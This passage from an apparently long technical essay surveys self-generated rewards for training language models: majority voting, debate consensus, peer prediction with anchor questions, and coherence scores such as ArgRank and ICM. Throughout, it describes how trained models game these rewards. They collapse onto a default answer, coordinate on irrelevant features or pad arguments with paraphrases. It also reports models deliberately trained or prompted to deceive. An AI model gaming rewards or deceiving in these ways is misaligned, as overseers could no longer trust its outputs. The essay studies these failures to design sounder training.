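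Other runs fail without settling on one answer for every problem. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, training Llama-3.1-8B on votes over a set of competition problems raised its single-sample accuracy from 12.4% to 49.5%, but its pass@32 was only 50.0%. The model was therefore right nearly every time on about half of the problems and never right in 32 attempts on the other half. The same model trained on the true answers reached 88.2% on single samples and 95.0% with 32.

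Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked agreement and accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The share of samples that matched the most common answer rose much faster when the model was rewarded by voting than when it was rewarded for true answers. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement had reached its limit. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% is an upper bound rather than a fair target, because that model trained on the answers to its own test.

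The majority vote can also become less accurate during training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that when three Qwen models trained on majority votes over the MATH problem set, the accuracy of the majority answer dropped sharply, so the models were then producing worse training labels than they had at the start.

An audit that reports only how often the rewards were correct can miss that the vote is rewarding wrong answers. Suppose that of 32 responses, eight share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other 22 each give a different wrong answer. The vote rewards the eight and gives 0 to the rest, which is correct for the 22 but not for the two right responses. Its rewards are therefore 69% accurate, even though every response it rewarded was wrong.

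Shen and colleagues therefore separated the two kinds of error when they audited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during majority-vote training. The overall accuracy of the rewards barely changed, from 94.67% at the start to 94.21% at the end, but in the last part of the run, 82% of the errors were rewards given to wrong responses. To reduce these errors, they trained a second model on questions with known answers to recognise wrong majorities and right minorities, then used it to check the votes on new questions. On the same 92,160 responses, the checked vote rewarded 73% fewer wrong answers than the plain vote, though it also withheld the reward from more right ones. Final accuracy improved in all nine configurations. The second model provides the kind of outside signal that symmetric exploration lacks, but training it requires some labelled questions.

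In that audited configuration, training on the plain vote worked nearly as well as training on the answer key. The original model scored 21.9%, and training raised its score to about 69.6% with the vote and 70.9% with the answer key. The vote's rewards were already about 95% accurate, so there was little to correct.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The equation for a single question predicts that training on a wrong majority answer makes the model worse at that question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this misses most of what happens in practice, because each update combines many questions. They estimated that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from training on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

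Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update that the true answers would have produced on the same responses. The two differ only on questions where the majority is wrong. Each of these questions adds an error, which can be pictured as an arrow in the space of the model's parameters. The sum of 256 errors of equal size is 256 times as long as one error if they all point the same way, but only about 16 times as long if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel.

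For large batches, the part of the voting update that points away from the true one, relative to the size of the true update, approaches

ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the true update on one question. The value ρ_e measures how closely the errors on different questions align, and ρ_g measures the same for the true updates. If the errors have nothing in common, ρ_e is zero, so the whole expression is zero regardless of how many majorities are wrong.

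To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the same direction as the update from the true rewards, with an estimated cosine of 1.01. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. They then flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine fell to 0.29, and it became negative when they flipped 31% this way. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses and had a cosine of 0.997. On five models from two families, they could not distinguish the expected direction of the voting update from that of the true-reward update.

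The effect also appeared on problems the model had not trained on. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66. Wilson and colleagues estimate that resampling alone would have produced about a third as many corrections. The order of the answers had therefore changed on those 13 problems, which cannot happen under the theory for one isolated question.

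Even so, training on true answers finished ahead. On a broader set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training mostly improved single answers, which became more likely to match what the model would already have chosen by a vote. The runs were also short. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The researchers did not analyse what happened after step 20.

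This account is compatible with the long runs that collapse. Rewarding a habit of answering 0 changes the model in the same way on every question, so it is an extreme case of errors that reinforce each other. Early in training, the wrong majorities are mostly different mistakes on different questions, and their effects on the model cancel. If one default answer begins to win votes on many questions, the effects add up, and each update makes that answer more common. Nobody has yet measured the errors during a collapse, so this is an inference from the two sets of results.

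### What separates gain from collapse

He and colleagues compared a range of rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including votes and several measures of confidence. With all of them, performance rose and then fell. The timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on the details of the training method. Training helped where the model's confidence initially matched its correctness, and failed badly where it did not. A developer with a few labelled questions can check this before training by comparing how common the most common answer is with how often it is right.

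The model's earlier training matters for the same reason. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested as released, only the Qwen versions specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B improved only after they trained it on worked solutions with the reasoning written out, and it improved more when they also continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. In their tests with very few training questions, Llama gave more varied responses than Qwen but still learned less, so variety alone was not enough.

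Hard questions make the collapse happen sooner. Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems without a collapse, and reached roughly the same accuracy as training on the full set with true answers. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers already agreed most. This filter would keep questions that the model consistently gets wrong, so it is useful only if such questions are rare.

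Small training sets are safer than large ones. When Shafayat et al. trained on just 30 problems, the model settled on an answer to each, so all the samples agreed and the updates stopped. He et al. likewise found that small sets avoided collapse, even when the initial majority was wrong on every question. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, runs on up to 128 problems remained stable. On a small set, a model can earn the reward by fixing its answer to each question separately. With a constant supply of new questions, training instead favours a habit that produces agreement on questions the model has never seen, such as giving a default answer.

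The training target can also change with the model. In ordinary majority-vote training, the policy that earns the reward also casts the votes, so it can earn more by changing the majority answer. Shafayat and colleagues removed this feedback by recording the original model's votes once and training on those, which made training much more stable with comparable accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that the recorded votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided much less of the true update. Both findings can hold, since the first concerns the final accuracy of long runs and the second concerns the quality of individual updates. They suggest that fresh votes are more useful per step as long as the policy isn't gaming the vote, and that recorded votes are safer for a long run without an answer key.

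### Training on the outcome of a debate

The experiments described so far took independent samples from one model. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead trained on agreement that agents had reached through discussion. In its method, MACA, three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The majority final answer becomes the label for that question. Responses that match it count as good examples and the others as bad ones.

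Samanta and colleagues used these labels in several ways, including GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the recorded majority, and two forms of preference learning. In each case they fixed the labels before training began. A model that learned to answer 0 to everything would match the label only on questions where the earlier debate had ended in 0, so the shortcut from the matching game would earn almost no reward.

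After training, a Qwen model of 2 billion parameters improved in both agreement and accuracy on GSM8K. The share of debates in which all three agents gave the same answer rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, and the accuracy of the group's answer rose from 49.6% to 63.1% with the better of the two preference methods. Training on debate labels also worked about as well as training on true ones. When Samanta and colleagues trained Llama-8B with GRPO and then had it debate, it scored 44.8% on MATH and 84.2% on GSM8K with debate labels, compared with 48.6% and 83.2% with true labels. The untrained model had scored 32.8% and 74.0%.

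Some of the gain came from models finishing their answers. The experiments limited each response to 256 tokens, and before training, 13.8% of the Qwen responses on GSM8K contained no readable answer. Training reduced this to 0.6%. Two agents cannot agree if one reaches the limit before answering, so shorter responses raise both agreement and accuracy without better reasoning. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted when they tested the models without the limit, which suggests brevity does not explain all of the gain.

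They also compared the method with training on a plain majority vote taken before any discussion. The table gives the change in single-agent accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion, GRPO | +24.5 | −22.3 | +4.8 | −13.5 |
| Vote without discussion, preference learning | +15.9 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +12.9 |
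| Vote after debate, preference learning | +23.8 | +3.7 | +7.3 | +18.2 |

The results in the top and bottom rows differ sharply for the two Llama models, but those rows differ in both the learning algorithm and the source of the votes. The middle row separates the effects of the two changes. For Llama-8B, switching to preference learning accounts for 26.4 points of the difference, and adding the debate accounts for another 5.3. The debate helped in all four cases, but it was not the main reason the Llama models stopped getting worse.

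MACA shows that training on consensus can work in a real discussion when the labels are fixed and the majority is right often enough. It provides less evidence about discussion training in which agents are rewarded for agreeing as they talk. Samanta and colleagues also repeated the cycle of debate and training, and found further but diminishing improvements. In each repetition, the trained model produces the next set of labels, which brings back some of the feedback that a fixed set removes.

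Agents in a live discussion can also agree by copying one another's answers, which some models tend to do before any training. Independent samples cannot copy, so they can match only if the policy already favours the same answer. A group that always followed its first speaker would agree every time but still give different answers to different questions. The count of final answers, which exposes an "always 0" policy, would therefore look normal.

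A rise in accuracy during the discussion does not rule out copying. After training with MACA, the average accuracy of the Llama-8B agents on GSM8K rose from 77.7% in the opening round to 81.2% in the final one. The agents may have weighed one another's arguments, but accuracy would also rise if they switched to the majority answer without reading the reasons, as long as the majority was usually right.

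## Paying for informative agreement: peer prediction and spot checks

A developer can repair an agreement reward by paying only for agreement that depends on the question. Two agents that always answer A would match even if they were answering different questions. Two agents that follow their clues match more often on the same question than on unrelated ones. The repair subtracts the second kind of match from the first:

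score = (chance of a match on the same question) − (chance of a match on two unrelated questions)

In the matching game, where each agent's clue is right 70% of the time, honest agents match on 58% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.08. Agents that always answer A match on 100% of both, so they earn 0.

The subtraction also keeps honesty the better strategy when the partner often ignores its clue. Suppose the partner does this on a fraction h of the questions and answers A instead. Under plain agreement, always answering A became the best reply once h passed 14%. With the subtraction, an agent that follows its clue earns 0.08(1 − h) and one that always answers A earns nothing, so following the clue is better unless the partner always answers A. But the advantage shrinks as h grows, so a policy that has nearly collapsed has little incentive to return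 to honesty.

In GRPO, the amount subtracted from the reward has to depend on the answer, because subtracting the same amount from every output for a question doesn't change the advantages. The amount should be how often the other agents give that answer on other questions. If they answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, the reward is 0.1 for a matching A and 0.9 for a matching B.

### From one question to many

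Economists call such rules peer prediction. They devised them for tasks with no answer key, such as product reviews and refereeing. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed converting each person's report into a prediction of what another person will report. They scored the prediction with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

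In the matching game, a report of B implies a 58% chance that the partner also reports B. One proper scoring rule sets an agent's reward to the natural logarithm of the probability its report implied for the partner's actual report. Honest agents then average −0.68, while an agent that misreports to an honest partner averages −0.73. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. But if both agents always answer A, each receives log 0.58, or about −0.54, so uninformative agreement gives the highest reward.

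*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes the advantage of the most common answer. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and answers score highly when they are "more common than collectively predicted". If 30% of people answer Y when the group expected 20%, Y scores well even though most people chose something else. The designer does not need to know the probabilities in advance, but the method's guarantee requires a very large number of respondents.

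Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) introduced the subtraction across questions in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. They wanted to pay crowd workers for judging images or grading essays, where a lazy worker could approve everything. Their rule needs only a few reports per question, as long as each worker judges several questions and each question has two possible answers.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the rule to more than two answers. For each pair of clues i and j, they compute

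Δ_ij = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

which is positive when the two clues occur together more often than chance would produce. In the matching game, Δ is 0.04 for each of the two matching pairs and −0.04 for each mismatched pair. Honest agents collect the matching entries, which add up to 0.08. Every row and column of Δ sums to zero, so an agent that gives the same answer regardless of its clue earns nothing on average.

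With more possible answers, paying only for exact matches can reward misreporting. On a five-point scale, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 will often have a partner who thinks it deserves a 2. Both can earn more by reporting 1 whether they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer grades on 104 questions from online courses. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their *correlated agreement* rule instead pays for any pair of answers with a positive Δ, so graders no longer need to change their reports to match.

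| Rule | What the designer needs | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | The probabilities linking one agent's clue to another's | Honesty is an equilibrium, though empty agreement may pay more |
| Prelec | A prediction from every respondent, and very many respondents | Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two possible answers, several questions per agent, and agents at least as accurate as guessing | Honesty with full effort is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more |
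| Shnayder and colleagues | Several questions per agent, and the sign of Δ for each pair of answers, which can be estimated from many reports | No strategies pay more than honesty, and ignoring the clue pays strictly less |

These guarantees assume that the agents have nothing in common to go on except the clues that the designer wants them to report.

### Agreeing on an irrelevant feature

Suppose both agents answer A when a question has an odd number of words and B when it has an even number. If the questions are split evenly between odd and even, the agents match on every shared question and on half of the unrelated ones. They score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, more than six times the honest score, although only half their answers are right.

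More accurate agents narrow the gap but close it only at 100% accuracy. In this game, honest agents with accuracy a earn 2(a − ½)², which is 0.32 at 90% and 0.50 at 100%. The habit of relying on word count also spreads as easily as always answering A did under plain agreement. If the partner relies on word count for a fraction h of the questions, an agent earns 0.5h by doing the same and 0.08(1 − h) by following its clue. Relying on word count earns more once h exceeds 14%, the same threshold as before.

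*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) generalizes this objection. Students grading an essay, for example, can coordinate on its length and formatting without reading it. The proof considers two kinds of information that agents could report honestly in equilibrium, one of which pays at least as well as the other. If the designer wants the one that pays less, reporting it honestly isn't the best-paid equilibrium. A designer who sees only the reports and doesn't know how each kind of information is distributed can't rule this out. If the information the designer wants also takes effort to obtain, there are always settings in which every agent prefers to coordinate on something irrelevant.

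Shnayder and colleagues accept that the problem is pervasive, but give a condition under which their rule avoids it. The positive entries of Δ for the intended information must add up to more than agents could earn from any other feature. This condition is plausible when agents judge accurately and the irrelevant features are noisy, but it fails badly for the agents in the matching game.

Copies of one language model are a difficult case because they are likely to react to a feature in the same way and make the same mistakes. Suppose the two agents' clues are always identical and are wrong on 30% of questions. Honest reports would score 0.50, compared with 0.08 when the errors are independent, even though the agents are equally accurate in both cases. A developer who compares scores between groups could therefore mistake shared errors for better judgement.

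Discussion gives agents another way to coordinate. If everyone copies the first speaker, and that speaker answers A half the time, the group again earns 0.50. Peer prediction therefore does not prevent conformity if the developer applies it to answers agents write after reading one another. It is better suited to the opening round, before agents exchange messages.

### Adding questions with known answers

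To make the irrelevant feature less profitable, a developer can mix in *anchor questions*, whose answers are known. Suppose they make up a share q of all questions, and the score on an anchor compares the agent's answer with the true one, with the same subtraction. Honest agents earn 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 on anchors and agents that use word count earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Honesty pays more overall when

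0.2q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.5(1 − q), or 0.2q > 0.42(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 0.68. A developer who has answers to two-thirds of the questions hardly needs peer prediction.

If the developer multiplies the anchor score by w, the condition becomes q > 0.42/(0.42 + 0.2w), so a heavier reward on anchors lowers the share needed. Breaking a habit that both agents already have takes a slightly larger share, because the first agent to switch to honesty loses its matches with the other.

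| Weight on anchors | Share needed for honesty to pay more | Share needed to break an established habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 71% |
| 10 | 17% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.4% |

Smaller shares can still help prevent the habit from forming. With 10% anchors at a weight of 10, an agent earns more by following its clue unless its partner relies on word count for more than 52% of the questions. Without anchors, that threshold is 14%. A policy that starts out mostly honest may therefore stay honest during training, even though a fully dishonest pair would earn more.

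Heavy weights can let chance errors on a few anchors dominate the update. At a share of 2%, a batch of 128 questions contains only two or three anchors on average. In GRPO, the developer has to multiply the advantages by the weight, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any weight applied to the raw rewards.

None of this works if the agents can recognise the anchors, because they could then answer the anchors honestly and use word count for everything else. Anchors from a familiar benchmark would be easy to pick out among unsolved research questions.

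Once a designer has anchors, peer prediction may not be worth adding. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared it with a simpler scheme that scores agents on the checked items and gives a constant reward on the rest. They proved that the simpler scheme needs no more checks than peer prediction, under a condition that every peer-prediction rule they knew of meets. The simpler scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other agents do. In the matching game, if following the clue reduces an agent's payoff by the equivalent of 0.02 per question, the simpler scheme requires 10% anchors and peer prediction requires 71%.

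Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, had called random checks very wasteful at the scale needed. They proved that under their rule, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted agent reports on each question. The two results differ because a lazy agent in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model can only guess or give a fixed answer, which earns nothing, so any chance of a trusted partner makes honesty better. When lazy agents can instead report a shared feature, they earn a positive amount, which the checks have to outweigh.

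In GRPO, a constant reward provides no training signal, so the simpler scheme amounts to training on the anchors alone. That is the natural baseline for peer prediction in discussion training, and the unlabelled questions are useful only if training on them improves on it.

### What people did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people choose the honest equilibrium when other equilibria pay more, using more than 3,000 workers recruited online. In the game's story, children visit one of two types of house, which give out two kinds of sweet in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child according to what all the children claimed. The workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not communicate, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each received $1.00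 plus a bonus equal to their average payment in the game, which could be between $0.10 and $1.50.

The payments followed a rule by Jurca and Faltings that includes the method of Miller and colleagues as a special case. In one example, honest players average 0.91, while a group that always names the same sweet earns 1.50 or 1.20, depending on the sweet. Where uninformative strategies paid more than honesty, most players settled on one of them. When other versions of the rule paid less for unanimous claims or made them unstable, players avoided those claims but still did not become honest. In games without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful, so the payments made reporting less honest.

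The experiment shows that people can find a profitable convention by watching one another's reports, but it did not test the subtraction across questions, under which a fixed claim earns nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown note that other experiments have found mostly truthful reporting. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations of learning agents in which honesty was much more stable under rules that made it the strategy with the highest reward. These simulations are closer to training than experiments with people are.

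### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used peer prediction to improve a group's verdicts without changing any model's weights. One model answers questions, and three models of about 7 billion parameters, called discriminators, each label the answers correct or incorrect. For each pair of discriminators, the method splits the questions into two sets and counts how often the pair gave each combination of labels. It then computes a determinant for each set:

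(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (the two mixed combinations multiplied together)

Each discriminator's payment is the product of the two determinants, summed over its partners. If a pair labels everything "correct", both determinants are zero and the pair earns nothing. Using the irrelevant feature, word count, is even more profitable here than in the matching game. With the numbers from that game, the expected determinant is proportional to 0.04 for honest agents and 0.25 for agents that use word count. Because the payment multiplies two determinants, the word-count pair earns about 39 times as much as an honest pair.

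Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a discriminator's best strategy whatever the others do, if the discriminators' errors are independent and each discriminator uses one strategy for all questions. A discriminator that reverses every label gets the same reward, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Their proof that learning converges on honesty therefore assumes that learning starts near honesty. The updates also adjust the label probabilities for each question separately, so a discriminator can move towards its partners' labels one question at a time. The theorem does not cover this strategy.

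After ten rounds of updates, the majority verdict scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best baseline. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, it scored 70.7% compared with 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it scored 22.5% compared with 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

On ARC-Challenge, the discriminators started at 57%, 60% and 83%, and all finished at 85% or 86%. The two weaker models may have learned to use their partners' judgement or just adopted the strongest model's labels. The comparison with the baseline that rewarded agreement does not isolate the benefit of the determinant, because that baseline paired each discriminator with a generator instead of the other discriminators.

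Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, went further and trained a model's weights on a peer-prediction score. Several models answer a question separately. A small model, called the expert, then estimates how likely another participant's answer is, with and without seeing the answer being scored:

score = log P(other answer | scored answer) − log P(other answer)

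An answer earns credit when it helps the expert predict the other answer. The expert's prediction without that answer serves the same purpose as the unrelated questions, because the expert can already expect an answer that everyone always gives.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. Preference training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on a judge model's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on the accuracy of a Llama model that had not been trained on deceptive answers.

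Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score is robust to optimisation. The test was fairly mild because they fixed the preference pairs in advance. The model could not try new kinds of answer, see which scored well and produce more of them, as it could in reinforcement learning.

They also used the score purely for evaluation, to detect models prompted to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing, while peer prediction remained effective at size differences of more than 100 times. Their explanation is that a weak expert relies heavily on the answer it is shown because it cannot solve the question itself, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

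A larger expert can make the score misleading. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between score and correctness on individual answers was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. A judge of the same size reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject. Average score and average accuracy correlated at 0.80 across mathematical topics, but at 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, which is another use for anchors.

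The theorem covers a single participant that turns deceptive while the rest stay honest. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher against two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. Copies of one policy change together, so a group of four can go from no deceivers to four without ever having just one, the case the theorem covers.

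## Rewarding coherence: discussions that hang together and are false

A *coherence* reward gives agents a higher score when their statements support one another. It suits questions that need a long argument, such as why a bridge failed or whether a treaty is likely to last. Rewarding coherence is sensible because two statements that contradict each other can't both be true, but statements can also support one another when all of them are false.

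Developers can score coherence in several ways. The simplest is to have a judge rate how coherent a discussion is, which works only until the agents learn to manipulate the judge. Developers can also use an *entailment model*, which estimates whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or is neutral. The score can then be the share of pairs in which the first statement supports the second. Another method is to link the statements in a graph and give the most credit to those supported by other well-supported statements. A language model can also supply the score by estimating how predictable each statement or label is from the rest.

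### Why repetition scores well

Suppose a group discussing whether a bridge is safe makes six distinct claims about its design, materials, traffic and inspection record. Six claims form 15 pairs. If the entailment model finds support in 12 of them, the discussion scores 12/15, or 0.80. A second group says "the bridge is safe" in six different wordings. The claims in all 15 pairs support each other, so the discussion scores 1.00. The second group has given no reasons, and its score would be the same if the bridge were unsafe.

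The same incentive applies to each message. Suppose an agent in the first group adds a seventh statement. If the statement paraphrases a claim that four of the others already support, it adds five supporting pairs and the score rises slightly, to 17/21, or 0.81. If it instead mentions a recent flood that nobody has considered, and the entailment model rates it as neutral towards everything else, the score falls to 12/21, or 0.57, even though the flood may be the most important fact in the discussion.

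Removing paraphrases before scoring does not solve the problem. The agents could say that the bridge can carry 60 tonnes, that it can carry 50, and so on down to 10. These are six different claims, and in every pair the stronger claim implies the weaker one and so supports it, even though the group has in effect made only one claim about the bridge's strength.

Philosophers have had similar trouble defining coherence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. Laurence BonJour proposed that a set of beliefs is more coherent the more connections there are between its members, which tends to favour larger sets. One suggested correction is to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs. That would not deter paraphrasing. If each pair of paraphrases counts as one connection, six paraphrases score 2.5 and twelve score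 5.5.

Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / [P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)]

For *n* repetitions of one claim, this measure equals 1/P(A)ⁿ⁻¹. Repeating a claim with a probability of 0.5 six times therefore scores 32, while repeating one with a probability of 0.1 six times scores 100,000. Used as a reward, the measure would favour repetition, especially of improbable claims. A rival measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives paraphrases a score of 1 however many there are, but 1 is also the highest possible score.

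### ArgRank

There is very little direct evidence about discussions trained for coherence. In one of the few attempts, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues built a scoring method called ArgRank and used it to train a debating model, DebateGPT.

ArgRank treats each utterance in a debate as a point in a graph. For every ordered pair of utterances, an entailment model produces a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 is a strong attack, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong support. ArgRank then runs PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, which repeatedly distributes each utterance's rating to the others in proportion to these weights. Support from a highly rated utterance therefore counts for more. A party's score is the average rating of its utterances, scaled so that the parties' scores add up to 1.

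This method also favours paraphrase. Suppose two parties each make three statements. The first party's are paraphrases that support one another with a weight of 1, while the second party's are distinct and support one another with a weight of 0.8. All the weights between the parties are neutral. With PageRank's usual damping factor of 0.85, the party that repeats itself wins by about 53% to 47%. Conceding a point also lowers a party's rating, because an utterance that supports an opponent passes more of its rating to that opponent. The party recovers the loss only if it receives enough support in return.

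To train DebateGPT, Bricman and colleagues had one model write the utterances of every party, scored the parties with ArgRank, and updated the model to favour what the high-scoring parties had said. They then discarded the debates and generated new ones with the updated model. They expected this to teach the model to make the strongest possible case for whichever position it was given. They hoped that comparing the cases would then reveal which position was easiest to defend.

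Bricman and colleagues tested whether entailment models could distinguish a valid form of argument from a fallacy that resembles it. The valid form concludes that the dog does not detect an intruder from "if the dog detects an intruder, it barks" and "the dog does not bark". The fallacy concludes that the dog does not bark from the same rule and "the dog does not detect an intruder", although the dog may bark for another reason. On 200 such examples, the smallest model scored about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the largest about 0.48. When the researchers recombined the clauses to make arguments with the same logical forms but less plausible content, models of every size performed close to chance. The models were probably responding to whether the statements made intuitive sense together. An agent trained on their scores would learn to make arguments that sound plausible, whether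 or not the conclusions follow.

Bricman and colleagues also tested ArgRank on 35 short debates they had generated with ChatGPT. In 54% of the debates, it picked the same winner as a majority of three human judges. A more traditional method from the study of argumentation matched the judges in 80%, but it relied on people to translate the arguments into a formal language and specify which premises should prevail in a conflict.

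After training, DebateGPT beat its original version in 59% of 64 debates. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in twelve. ArgRank also seems to have determined the winners, in which case even a clear victory would show only that training had raised the proxy reward.

Bricman later described the preliminary results as poor and said he had only aimed to get the ideas running. He proposed dropping ArgRank in favour of the traditional methods, with a program to encode the arguments. A commenter had pointed out that the work did not show that training made the models better at arguing, and also doubted the link between winning an argument and finding the truth. An agent could search honestly for good arguments and still end up with ones shaped by the scoring method's other standards. The experiment shows that a developer can build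 a coherence reward without a reliable measure of support, but it was too weak to show whether such a reward produces coherent falsehoods in practice.

### Predicting each label from the others

Scoring by predictability has worked much better, although in a setting without discussion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which labels a set of items without an answer key. An item might be a proposed solution to a maths problem, with the label True or False. ICM searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

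U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − I(D).

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each item xᵢ, a pretrained language model estimates the probability of the label yᵢ given all the other items and their labels. The sum is high when the labels appear to follow a single concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. I(D) counts logical inconsistencies between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

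If labels are scored only on mutual predictability, giving every item the same label is an easy way to get a high score. Suppose there are 50 comparisons between two responses, each presented in both orders, for a total of 100 items. With the correct labels, the model might predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.9, so the log probabilities sum to −10.5. If every label is False, the pattern is obvious and the probability might be 0.99, which raises the sum to −1.0.

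The consistency term is meant to prevent this. Two responses can't each be better than the other, so the two versions of a comparison need opposite labels. Giving every item the same label breaks this rule for all 50 comparisons. The formula counts each violation twice, once from each side, for a penalty of 100. But with α at 50, the value Wen and colleagues started with, the identical labels in this example still score higher, at −50 − 100 = −150, than the correct labels, at −527. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the formula left many inconsistencies, so their algorithm also looks for contradictory pairs as it adds labels and tries to replace them with the best consistent combination.

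How much the rule excludes depends on the task. For maths solutions and factual questions, Wen and colleagues used the rule that two different answers cannot both be true. It excludes labelling every answer True but allows labelling every answer False. For comparisons, the rule excludes both uniform labellings but allows one in which the worse response always wins, or one in which the longer response always wins. Only the model's own concept of "better" can favour the intended labels over these.

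The importance of the consistency check varied widely between datasets. Without it, the algorithm almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between assistant responses. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this rarely happened, and removing the check made the results only moderately worse. A developer who tested the reward only on TruthfulQA could easily conclude that it was safe without the check.

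With the check in place, the labels were good. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on them and compared the results with those of models trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Assistant responses (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% with one person's label per item |

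They also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet by reinforcement learning. The assistant performed about as well on average as one trained with a reward model based on human labels, but was worse at maths and coding. A reward derived from coherence can therefore remain useful under substantial optimisation. But the labels were fixed before the assistant's training began, so the assistant could not raise its reward by making them more coherent, whereas agents rewarded for the coherence of their own discussion can raise their reward by making that discussion more coherent.

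Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. Coherence can bring out a concept the model already has, but the model needs other information to know which concept the developer has in mind.

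### Independence and truth

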